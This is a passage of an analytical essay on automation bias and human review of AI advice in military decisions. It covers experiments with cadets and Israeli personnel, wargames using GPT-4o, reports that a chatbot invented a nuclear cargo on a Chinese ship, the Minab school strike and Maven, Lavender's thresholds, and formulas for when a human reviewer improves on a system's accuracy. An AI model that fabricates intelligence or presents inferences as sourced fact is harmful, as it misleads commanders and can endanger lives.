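If the AI was right half the time, the cadets received correct advice in about 258 of their 516 rounds. The 229 supposed rejections would then mean that they rejected almost nine in ten correct answers. More likely, the count includes rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right. A cadet who correctly identified the aircraft, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as averse to algorithms.

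The 516 rounds in the table seem to include those in which the advice agreed with the first answer, although Kahn and colleagues say that they selected rounds in which it contradicted that answer. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions provided AI advice, so there would be about 524 rounds with AI advice, whether it agreed or not. That is close to the 516 in the table.

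The difference matters because the cadets were much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. If first answers in the easier test rounds were about as accurate as in practice, the cadets were initially wrong in about 60 of the rounds with correct advice and changed their answer in about 30 of those. The civilians were initially wrong in about 380 and changed their answer in about 80 of those.

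On this estimate, the cadets accepted a needed correction about half the time and the civilians about a fifth of the time, so the cadets would have been better both at accepting correct advice and at rejecting wrong advice. But the estimate is sensitive to how often the AI was right. If it had been right in a dozen more or a dozen fewer of the cadets' rounds, they would have accepted about two-thirds or about 30 per cent of needed corrections. Kahn and colleagues could settle this by reporting results for only the rounds in which a participant was wrong and the AI was right.

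They are right to care about false overrides as well as automation bias. Their example is the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say its crew had rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

### What might explain the cadets' caution

The difference in skill is one possible explanation. A person who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to a teammate's, so some of what looks like automation bias among the civilians may have been sensible. The gap between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice accuracy, but five practice rounds measure ability only crudely, and they can't show how sure a participant felt about a particular aircraft.

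Kahn and colleagues favour training as the explanation, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and it made "The Human and the Machine" its academic theme for 2024–25. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians did, and 14 per cent of them answered both factual questions correctly. They were also more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers. Civilians who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, but slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed.

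Yet neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice once the model controlled for group. If knowledge of AI had made the cadets more careful, better-informed participants should have followed wrong advice less often. The model might have missed such an effect because it tested only for a steady rise or fall, while the earlier survey had found a hump-shaped relationship. But the gap between the groups could also come from the academy's selection of its students, from military training unrelated to AI, or from cadets taking more care over a survey sent by their course director.

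Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, claims too much, because no one randomly assigned cadets to receive AI training. Horowitz was more careful, telling the publication that such training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often after advice from a well-tested adviser as after advice from one still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), while civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7 against 11.4 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets. The paper's summary tables give overall rates of changing answers about twice as high as those in its text, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

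Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but the researchers had randomised both the description and the accuracy in this experiment, so an adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as one described as untested. The cadets believed the description, and they would probably have believed a misleading one too. An officer with the same habit depends on whoever tested the system and on how honestly they reported the results.

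The two groups also took part at different times, the civilians in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that most people still know little about AI. This addresses the difficulty of the task but not what people imagined when they read the words "AI algorithm". The civilians also came from nine countries, while the cadets attended an American academy, and the statistical model doesn't adjust for nationality.

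Even if the cadets' caution is real, it may not extend to commanders or to advice from language models. Cadets have not yet commanded units in war or been through four nights of an exercise. The experiment couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no second chance to answer. The adviser only labelled things "friend" or "enemy", without giving reasons or replying to objections, although Defense One wrote of people trusting "a mistaken chatbot". Jones and colleagues found that students abandoned confident, correct answers far more often after a conversation than after a one-line message, so a cadet who resists a label might still be persuaded by an argument.

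### Approving a strike

The Israeli experiments came closer to a real military decision. *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, published online July 2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built and tested a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting. The outline of their project, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left open whether participants would defer to AI because it seemed objective or prefer human analysts because they doubted the AI.

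Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, adds that giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap. The paper's abstract, which the security writer Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, makes the slightly weaker claim that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. Neither account gives the size of the effects.

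Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias. But as he describes them, the experiments measured whether people approved strikes, not whether they followed wrong advice. Officers can trust a machine less than a human analyst and still trust it too much. If, to take invented figures, they approved 90 per cent of human recommendations and 80 per cent of identical machine ones, they might still approve most of the machine's wrong recommendations.

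The same problem affects the encouraging result about explanations. Let s be the share of recommendations that are sound, H the share of sound ones that officers approve, and F the share of unsound ones that they approve. The overall approval rate is

$$A=sH+(1-s)F.$$

When an explanation raises A, it may have raised H, F or both. Its designers want it to raise H. In the following invented example, 80 per cent of the system's recommendations are sound.

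| | Sound strikes approved (%) | Unsound strikes approved (%) | All strikes approved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 75 | 50 | 70 |
| Explanation improves judgement | 90 | 40 | 80 |
| Explanation only reassures | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The last column alone doesn't show whether officers' judgement improved or whether they only felt reassured. Officers evaluated recommendations more thoughtfully, which is a good sign, but people can feel helped by an explanation and still judge worse, as Palod and colleagues' participants did with reasoning traces.

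A better test would plant checkable errors in some of the recommendations, such as an outdated address or a phone that had changed hands, and count how many the officers caught with and without explanations. This would work for facts about a target. It would work less well for proportionality, the legal rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, because reasonable officers can disagree about what counts as excessive. An officer who refuses a strike because it would kill too many civilians may have no complaint about the algorithm. Comparing approvals of human and machine recommendations is informative here, but it doesn't show which group of officers decided correctly.

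### Why cautious soldiers may still approve in seconds

Press accounts of the war in Gaza describe much less cautious reviewers. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, repeats a report by +972 Magazine that reviewers came to rubber-stamp recommendations within a few seconds. The systems involved include Lavender, which Israeli intelligence used to identify suspected militants. In an article carried by the NZ Herald, an intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation, and the Israeli military said that its tools had, if anything, made a human-led process more accurate. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by the Washington Post, think the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They think the way Israeli forces used Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept.

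An officer's signature shows little about how carefully the officer looked, so the official's answer doesn't refute the reports. But even if the reports are accurate, they don't contradict *Black Box Warfare*. A soldier may distrust a system and still approve its recommendation in 20 seconds because 50 more are in the queue, or because a superior has already decided that the system's output is good enough. Participants in a survey experiment face neither pressure. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about their own results. Senior officers could write standing procedures that require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and the fault would then lie with those officers. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing this with whole teams in a laboratory.

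Even if officers are more cautious about targets generated by AI, they can end up approving more strikes because there are so many more targets. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 80 per cent of the analysts' targets but only 60 per cent of the AI system's (again, invented rates), they would approve 80 strikes a year from the analysts' list and 10,950 from the AI system's. Shereshevsky considers this the deeper risk, though he and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue for it from theory rather than data. International humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike everything they were allowed to.

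The US military used Anthropic's Claude with Palantir's Maven system to select and prioritise targets in its operations against Iran and Venezuela, according to a commentary published by Georgia Tech (2026). The commentary cites a Washington Post report that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but we can't tell from this average how long anybody spent on each, since many teams work in parallel and planners may have chosen some of the targets well beforehand. Still, operations at this speed make the lack of experiments on soldiers using language models harder to justify.

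### What senior officers say they would trust

Senior officers also express reservations about AI when researchers ask them directly. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College in October 2023. The American military draws its generals and admirals from these officers. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which shows people made-up profiles with several features varied at random to work out how much each feature affects their answers.

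Each officer read nine profiles of a new AI military technology used in a large war. The profiles differed in nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much humans controlled it, how many civilians died, how many American soldiers it saved and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust in each technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

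Civilian deaths affected officers' trust the most, with average trust falling to 0.47 at the highest level of deaths, 0.31 lower than at the lowest. Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted systems that shared control with a human (0.68) more than fully autonomous ones (0.59), and full autonomy reduced their trust further when the purpose was to strike. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, and American regulation raised it nearly as much. Whether China or Russia had also adopted the technology made no clear difference.

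One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but conceded that it would be a large part of the future. An earlier study of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow fits this pattern. According to Kahn and colleagues, it found that cadets trusted AI in principle but held conservative views about how to use and oversee it.

Lushenko argues that his results contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines, but the results only show officers' opinions. His profiles included the system's precision and the number of deaths, neither of which an officer reading a recommendation before a strike knows for certain. He also asked about trust in a technology that forces would use in the field, but presents the results as evidence about strategic decision-making. An officer may sincerely want human oversight and still accept plausible AI advice when tired.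 Lushenko notes that a survey can't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

### Staff officers with a language model

The closest thing to a test of that situation is a pair of exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe how officers used Donovan, a Scale AI tool that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

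In a wargame about the Pacific on 18 July, the organisers at first discouraged one team from using Donovan, the AI tool, because of what they had seen in earlier games. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked it for a solution. Donovan produced a plan that looked valid but didn't account for limits on resources. About thirty minutes into play, the players realised the plan wouldn't work, but one defended it anyway: "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the plan had anchored the team's thinking, meaning that the players kept reasoning from it even after they had grounds to drop it. They say this delay nearly made the team lose the game.

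This looks like automation bias among soldiers. But the story could also be read more hopefully, since the players did find the flaw and only one of them reportedly deferred to the machine. People also commonly anchor on a first proposal when no computer is involved. A confident colonel who proposed the same plan in the first five minutes might have held the team back for just as long, or longer, because junior officers may find a colonel harder to contradict. To separate the machine's influence from the effect of seeing any first draft, the organisers would have to give some teams the flawed plan under a human's name.

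In the other exercise, on 1 July, newly trained Army strategists wrote American policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so they didn't adopt its answer whole. But they left out Taiwan, which the model's answers never mentioned either. The facilitator had noticed students leaving it out since it became less prominent in the news.

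Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models can't perform abductive reasoning, which they define as drawing inferences about situations without precedent. A single exercise with one model can't support such a general claim. Writing about China often discusses Taiwan, so the case had precedent, and the model might well have mentioned Taiwan if asked which regional interests the proposal had neglected. The exercise does illustrate an error of omission, a kind of error that the West Point experiment couldn't measure. The students had a gap in their thinking, the model didn't alert them to it, and nobody looked further until a human facilitator pointed it out.

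Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and the War College is adding more generative AI to its games to explore the findings. Two episodes can't show how often staff officers accept a model's wrong answers, or whether civilians would accept them more often. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might make fewer mistakes about resources but give officers less reason to look for the rest.

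A controlled trial with a language-model adviser produced almost the opposite problem. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the simulation company CAE and the British defence laboratory Dstl had participants protect a simulated sensitive site by sending a drone, a patrol boat, guards and other units to deal with intruders and hazards. In half of the sessions, an assistant built from three OpenAI models suggested the next step and answered questions about it. Participants faced five threats in ten minutes in the easier sessions and fourteen, some at once, in the harder ones.

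The assistant's suggestions were credible, but it didn't measurably improve how people dealt with the threats or how fast they responded. Participants used it relatively little. They found that it took attention they needed elsewhere, and it made the workload feel heavier and the system less trustworthy, especially when they were busiest. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people under time pressure consulted a chatbot about a single puzzle on the screen, whereas these participants had a map to watch and reading advice added to their work.

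The participants were ten CAE employees with no military experience, so the trial can't show how soldiers would behave, and such a small trial could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. It does suggest that researchers who run the same test on a real staff should record how often officers open the assistant, because an officer who never reads the advice can't show automation bias or benefit from the advice.

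## How does a false answer reach a commander as fact?

In the experiments so far, one person read one answer and knew whether a machine had produced it. Commanders seldom see an answer in that form. An analyst or a junior officer asks the question, several people copy and shorten the answer, and the commander gets a paragraph in a report, a symbol on a map or an entry on a target list. Each person who handles a wrong answer has a chance to notice the error, but has less to check it against than the person before.

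Two American cases from the 2026 war with Iran have made this question urgent. In one, a chatbot's mistake about a cargo led US forces to prepare to board a Chinese ship. In the other, a missile strike based on old information hit a school. Most of what we know about both cases comes from journalists quoting unnamed officials, and AI's role in the school strike is disputed.

### What each reader loses

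Suppose the officer with the convoy accepts the wrong answer that her bridge has a 70-tonne limit, which is the limit for another bridge. The figure might then reach a commander as follows.

| Step | What people write or read | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Query | "Will the bridge take 60 tonnes?" | The existence of a second bridge, which she doesn't know about |
| Answer | "Yes, the limit is about 70 tonnes", with a link to a survey | How the model matched that survey to this bridge |
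| Formatted report | "Bridge limit: 70 tonnes (engineer survey)" | The link, the word "about" and the use of AI |
| Circulation | Two headquarters repeat the figure in their daily summaries | The officer's name, and the fact that both summaries have one origin |
| Planning | "Route A open to all vehicles" | The figure itself |
| Approval | A choice between Route A and Route B, with timings | Any sign that Route A depends on a bridge |

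Nobody in this example does anything unusual. Summaries are supposed to leave things out, because a commander who read every survey would not have time to decide. Staffs lost sources and caveats this way long before they had computers. But a properly formatted report used to be modest evidence that a trained person had spent some hours with the material. A language model can now produce the same format in seconds from an answer nobody has examined.

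The number of people in the chain can be falsely reassuring. If n people each have a chance d of catching an error, independently of one another, the error gets past all of them with probability

$$(1-d)^n.$$

If five people each independently have a 30 per cent chance of catching an error, it gets past all of them about 17 per cent of the time. But if only the first person can see the source and the other four rely on her, the error gets through 70 per cent of the time. The organisation may believe it has five checks when it has one. A planner who finds 70 tonnes in two summaries that repeat the same claim may also mistake them for two sources that agree, an error that intelligence officers call circular reporting.

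### The report on a Chinese ship

CNN reported the clearest known case on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). That spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command was looking at intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.

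The analyst asked a chatbot about the ship. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which retells CNN's story, the system combined open sources with secret signals intelligence from government databases. It wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

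The report circulated across the US military. Officials treated it as ordinary intelligence and planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

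All of this rests on four unnamed sources. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, so even the judgement that the report was false depends on those sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific special operations command answered CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either, according to the AFP account in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

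Nobody has identified the chatbot. CNN couldn't tell whether it was a commercial product or a government one, though the difference may be small. A former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) also cites a Pentagon announcement of 1 May about agreements to deploy technology from OpenAI, Google and several other companies on secret networks. If the analyst instead used a public chatbot, secret intelligence may have left the government's networks, which would be a serious breach in itself.

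Accounts also differ over who combined the sources. Ynetnews and Hindustan Times say the chatbot did, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed it a mix of secret and open material. An analyst who assembled that mix would at least have known which claims came from intercepted signals and which from public sources, whereas one who relied on the chatbot to fetch the material may never have known.

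Combining sources can also hide an error from someone who does check. For example, a manifest might list a type of pump, and an intercepted message might mention a buyer linked to a weapons laboratory. Both documents could be authentic and accurate, even though only the model's answer connects the pump to the buyer. A reviewer who opened each source would find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to ask what evidence connects the pump to the buyer, and a finished report may not show that the model inferred the connection.

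Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the episode an apparent "textbook example" of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although nobody has reported what the analyst checked before sending the report. The officers who planned the boarding trusted a colleague's report in a familiar format, so the term doesn't describe them if they learned only at the end that AI was involved. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were more reluctant to approve a strike when the intelligence came from an AI system, but people can't apply that caution if they don't know AI was used.

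Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that her years as an Air Force intelligence officer made the story all too believable. Bad intelligence officers, she said, have always failed to tell others how uncertain their sources were. In her view, AI makes it easier for them to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

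Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. One source said this was not an isolated case. Veteran intelligence officials added that AI increases the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. These are impressions, and nobody has published a count of such errors. The West Point cadets, who were also young, resisted wrong advice better than civilians their age, but no one has compared them with older analysts.

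TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has said which verification procedures, if any, the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. The most useful missing detail is why someone later checked it. If officers always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a nuclear power's ship, a safeguard worked, though very late. If someone just happened to become suspicious, the next false report could get through.

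Other news outlets lost details of CNN's story much as the chain of command loses details. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attributes the account of the planned interception to four sources, but that of the boarding party to only two. Ynetnews attributes both to all four. A TechRadar headline reads "nuclear arms on board", though CNN's sources had spoken of components. Someone who read only that headline would have no reason to suspect that anything had changed.

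Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have since asked for inspectors general to investigate both this episode and the Minab strike. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they want investigators to have unrestricted access and to look for other serious, undisclosed failures. Their letter relies on public reports and refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", so it doesn't independently confirm CNN's account. Neither Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth nor Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, appears to have replied publicly.

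The senators also wrote that good professional standards should ensure that no intelligence report contains AI-generated errors. No standard could prevent every error, whether a model or a person makes it. A more realistic aim is that readers can tell which statements came from a model and what those statements were based on.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg's investigation puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156 in early April. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists the prosecutor's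 figures as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Military Times gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, and no public account reconciles these numbers.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The building had been inside the compound until a wall was built to separate them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. Reuters found that by 2026 the school had been running for several years and had its own website and active social media accounts.

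The original mistake here may therefore have differed from the one about the ship. An analyst who marked the whole compound as military in 2012 could have been right, and the entry would then have become false later without any change to its wording. Readers need to know when somebody last confirmed such an entry, but that date is easy to leave out when plotting the site on a map. If the targeting image showed the compound before the wall was built, the image was at least nine years old when the missile hit.

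Stale target data was also a problem before language models existed. The United States partly blamed outdated maps and databases for its 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. So stale data alone does not show that AI caused the strike.

Palantir builds the Maven system for the American military. The journalist Katrina Manson explained in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment that Maven grew out of software that classified objects in drone footage and became a shared digital map of the battlefield with AI built in. The Washington Post reported that in the Iran war Maven suggested targets, ranked them and supplied precise coordinates.

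It also reported that the school was on an American target list, but it is unclear whether Maven suggested the school as a target. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) cites a former senior defence official who warned the Post against assuming that it did, because the site had probably been on target lists for years. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon has not published an answer.

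Maven could have contributed without nominating the school. If people had put the site on a list years earlier, the system might have ranked it highly or displayed it with exact coordinates beside targets confirmed that week. Either would have made an old entry look current. Staff might also have made an error of omission by not checking the site themselves, because they assumed a system that draws on so much data would have detected a change of use. No public evidence shows which of these happened, if any did.

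Bloomberg reported in September that, according to officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike on the Iranian school. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds staffing cuts to the list. That headline goes too far, since the Pentagon has published no such finding and Bloomberg lists AI as only one of several causes. "Over-reliance" is also a judgement about the people who used the system, and it could be correct even if the system worked as its designers intended.

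The official inquiry has moved slowly. Preliminary findings in early March pointed to outdated targeting information. An independent investigation began that month, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg in October that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, and that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections. A Pentagon official said that the investigation was continuing and that there were no updates. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of its completion.

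Keating, citing Bloomberg, describes upgrades Palantir has made to Maven, which are meant to make it recheck its underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. The system has a fair chance of finding the wall and the school's website if it compares the database entry with recent satellite images and public sources, but rereading the entry alone will only turn up the same military compound. Nobody has published a test of the change.

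The upgrade suggests that Palantir regarded old inputs as a weakness worth fixing, but it doesn't show that Maven chose the school. With the upgrade, officers who know that the system re-checks its own intelligence may do less checking themselves, as people tend to when automation is usually right.

### How long can anyone look?

The school was one of about 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so if one reviewer had looked at all 1,000 targets, always on duty and never pausing, each target would have got 86.4 seconds. An essay in War on the Rocks describes this as the time available for each targeting decision, but that is true only with a single reviewer. With k reviewers on duty at all times, N targets and a share v that somebody has already vetted and nobody looks at again, the average time for each remaining target is

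$$t=\frac{86{,}400\,k}{N(1-v)}\ \text{seconds}.$$

| Reviewers always on duty | Targets vetted beforehand | Time for each remaining target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 86.4 seconds |
| 10 | None | 14.4 minutes |
| 10 | 80 per cent | 72 minutes |

The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the targets or how many targets it had approved before the war, so nobody can say which row is closest to what happened. Militaries vet many fixed sites long in advance. If an intelligence officer, a lawyer and a commander must review every target in turn, the time each can spend on it depends on how many people with that job are on duty. The calculation shows that if a system doubles the number of targets, reviewers have half as long for each one unless somebody adds more reviewers, but it doesn't measure how long anyone spent looking.

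Vetting beforehand also has a weakness that matters for Minab. A site that had been on target lists for years would probably count as already vetted, so it would get none of the 72 minutes in the last row. Reviewers would spend their time on new targets and skip the old ones, whose information has had the most time to become outdated.

Rechecking the old entries need not take much work. If it takes ten minutes to compare a site with a recent satellite image and search for its name, 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours. That is a little over four weeks for one person, or one eight-hour day for about 21 people. The ten minutes are a guess, and some sites would take much longer. But planners can do this before a war starts, when they have more time, and then repeat it only for entries that have aged.

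Whether they do so depends on staffing. In May, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost or reassigned staff, that funding for its data platform had ended, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting, Military Times reported.

More time also wouldn't show a commander what the system left out. The War on the Rocks essay calls this the "triage trap", in which an AI-supported workflow determines which options a commander sees. A commander could spend an hour on each listed target and still not know about a better target, or a reason for restraint, that never reached the list.

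### Lavender and the threshold

The two accounts of Lavender, Israel's system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza, place the decisive failure at different points in the chain. If reviewers were the "rubber stamp" that +972 Magazine described, the failure came when they approved the system's recommendations. Keating, summarising that report, writes that they did so despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time.

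Kahn and colleagues argue that the system's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders had decided to accept. If they are right, the important decision came earlier, when someone decided how good the system's output had to be before people acted on it.

The threshold for listing someone as a militant can matter more than the care a reviewer takes. Suppose a system scores how likely each person is to be a militant. With a strict threshold, it lists 1,000 people, of whom 4 per cent (40 people) are not militants, while with a looser one it lists 10,000, of whom 10 per cent (1,000 people) are not.

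| Threshold | People listed | Wrongly listed | Left if reviewers catch none | Left if reviewers catch half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Loose | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

The looser list still has 500 people wrongly marked as militants after careful review, while the strict list has 40 with no review. The stricter threshold also leaves out many real militants, and weighing that military disadvantage is a commander's job. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar point to Congress about military AI in general. He said that if commanders decide a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine is working within a framework that people have set.

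A threshold also hides uncertainty from the next reader. Someone who scored just above it can look the same on a list as someone who scored far above it. On the Chinese ship, the doubt seems to have disappeared because nobody wrote it down, whereas with a threshold someone with authority decides that the doubt no longer matters, which is relevant to who should answer for the result.

Both accounts of Lavender could be true, because a reviewer who hurries may be doing what the commander expects. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the same hearing as Feldstein. To find out who or what controlled targeting decisions in Gaza, an investigator would need the orders that set the threshold, the scores that reviewers could see, and logs of how long reviewers took and how often they refused approval.

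## When does human review improve on the system's answer?

An investigator could use a log of refusals to see how often reviewers overruled a system, but not whether they were right to. If the system is more accurate than its reviewers, many of their refusals will be mistakes, and their independent judgement can make decisions worse. A short formula describes when this happens.

### The case for deferring

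Suppose a system answers 99 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, an officer working alone answers 80 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated (the figures are invented). When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the system is

$$\frac{0.99\times0.2}{0.99\times0.2+0.01\times0.8}\approx0.96.$$

If she keeps her own answer every time they disagree, she will be wrong in about 96 per cent of those cases, and her final accuracy will be 80 per cent, the same as without the system. The system is right so often that a disagreement usually means she has made a mistake, even if she has thought hard about the question.

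She should still overrule the system when the evidence against its answer is strong enough. The odds that any one answer is right are 99 to 1, so she needs evidence that is more than 99 times as likely to appear when the answer is wrong as when it is right. Her own contrary opinion is only four times as likely (80 per cent against 20). If she finds in the engineers' survey that the system has quoted the limit for a different bridge, that is easily strong enough.

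Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from a carrier. The flight computer sets the best angle for clearing the deck, and a pilot who corrects it makes a crash more likely. The flight manual tells pilots to try to "remain out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely, and they are still responsible for the aircraft.

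The example works because the Navy repeatedly launches the same aircraft in much the same way, so it can find out how good the computer is. A staff officer who asks a language model about an unfamiliar port has no comparable record.

### What a reviewer repairs and what she spoils

Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *d* the share of its errors that a reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overrides. Accuracy after review is

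$$A=a(1-f)+(1-a)d.$$

The first term counts the correct answers that survive her review, and the second counts the errors she repairs. Review raises accuracy only if

$$(1-a)d>af,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad a<\frac{d}{d+f}.$$

The following examples all assume a reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of the system's errors.

| System's accuracy (%) | Correct answers overridden (%) | Accuracy after review (%) |
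|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 93.25 |
| 95 | 1 | 97.05 |
| 99 | 1 | 98.61 |

In the first row, the reviewer corrects three answers in every hundred and spoils nearly five. The reviewer in the other two rows corrects and spoils answers at the same rates in both, but she improves the 95 per cent system and makes the 99 per cent one worse. The better system makes only ten errors in a thousand answers. She corrects six of them but spoils about ten of the 990 correct answers. At these rates, review lowers accuracy once the system is right more than 98.4 per cent of the time.

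Few people in the experiments so far reviewed nearly this well. Even with financial incentives and feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants rejected only 42 per cent of wrong answers, and they did not follow 8 per cent of right ones. Not every rejection of a wrong answer led to the right one, but even if it had, reviewers with these rates would lower the accuracy of any assistant that was right more than 84 per cent of the time.

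The formula also overrates good systems if it treats *d* as fixed, because people check less when a system is usually right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI assessed CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. For example, a system might improve from 90 to 93 per cent accuracy while its reviewers, checking less because of the improvement, go from correcting 60 per cent of its errors to correcting 10 per cent. If they override 1 per cent of correct answers throughout, accuracy after review falls from 95.1 to 92.8 per cent.

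### Counting harm instead of errors

Accuracy treats a collapsed bridge and a needless detour as one error each. Let *W* be the harm from acting on a wrong answer and *O* the harm from a false override. Review then reduces expected harm if

$$(1-a)dW>afO,\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{W}{O}>\frac{af}{(1-a)d}.$$

For the 99 per cent system, the right-hand side is 0.0099 divided by 0.006, or 1.65. Review lowers that system's accuracy, but it is still worth having if acting on a wrong answer does more than about 1.65 times the harm of a false override (ignoring the resources the review uses). Losing a vehicle and its crew through a bridge deck clearly meets that condition.

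An officer also needs less evidence to overrule the system when wrongly trusting it would do more harm than wrongly overruling it. If a collapse is 50 times as bad as a detour, she needs evidence that is only about twice as likely when the system's answer is wrong as when it is right, and her own contrary opinion is enough. She should probably take the detour, or at least hold the convoy until someone has looked at the survey.

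The same reasoning can favour deference. If a ship's crew wrongly overrides a warning of an incoming missile, the ship may sink, while firing at empty sky wastes a missile. But firing at an airliner kills everyone aboard, so nobody can work out the ratio of harms between the two errors without considering what else the target might be.

### What experiments on people and AI find

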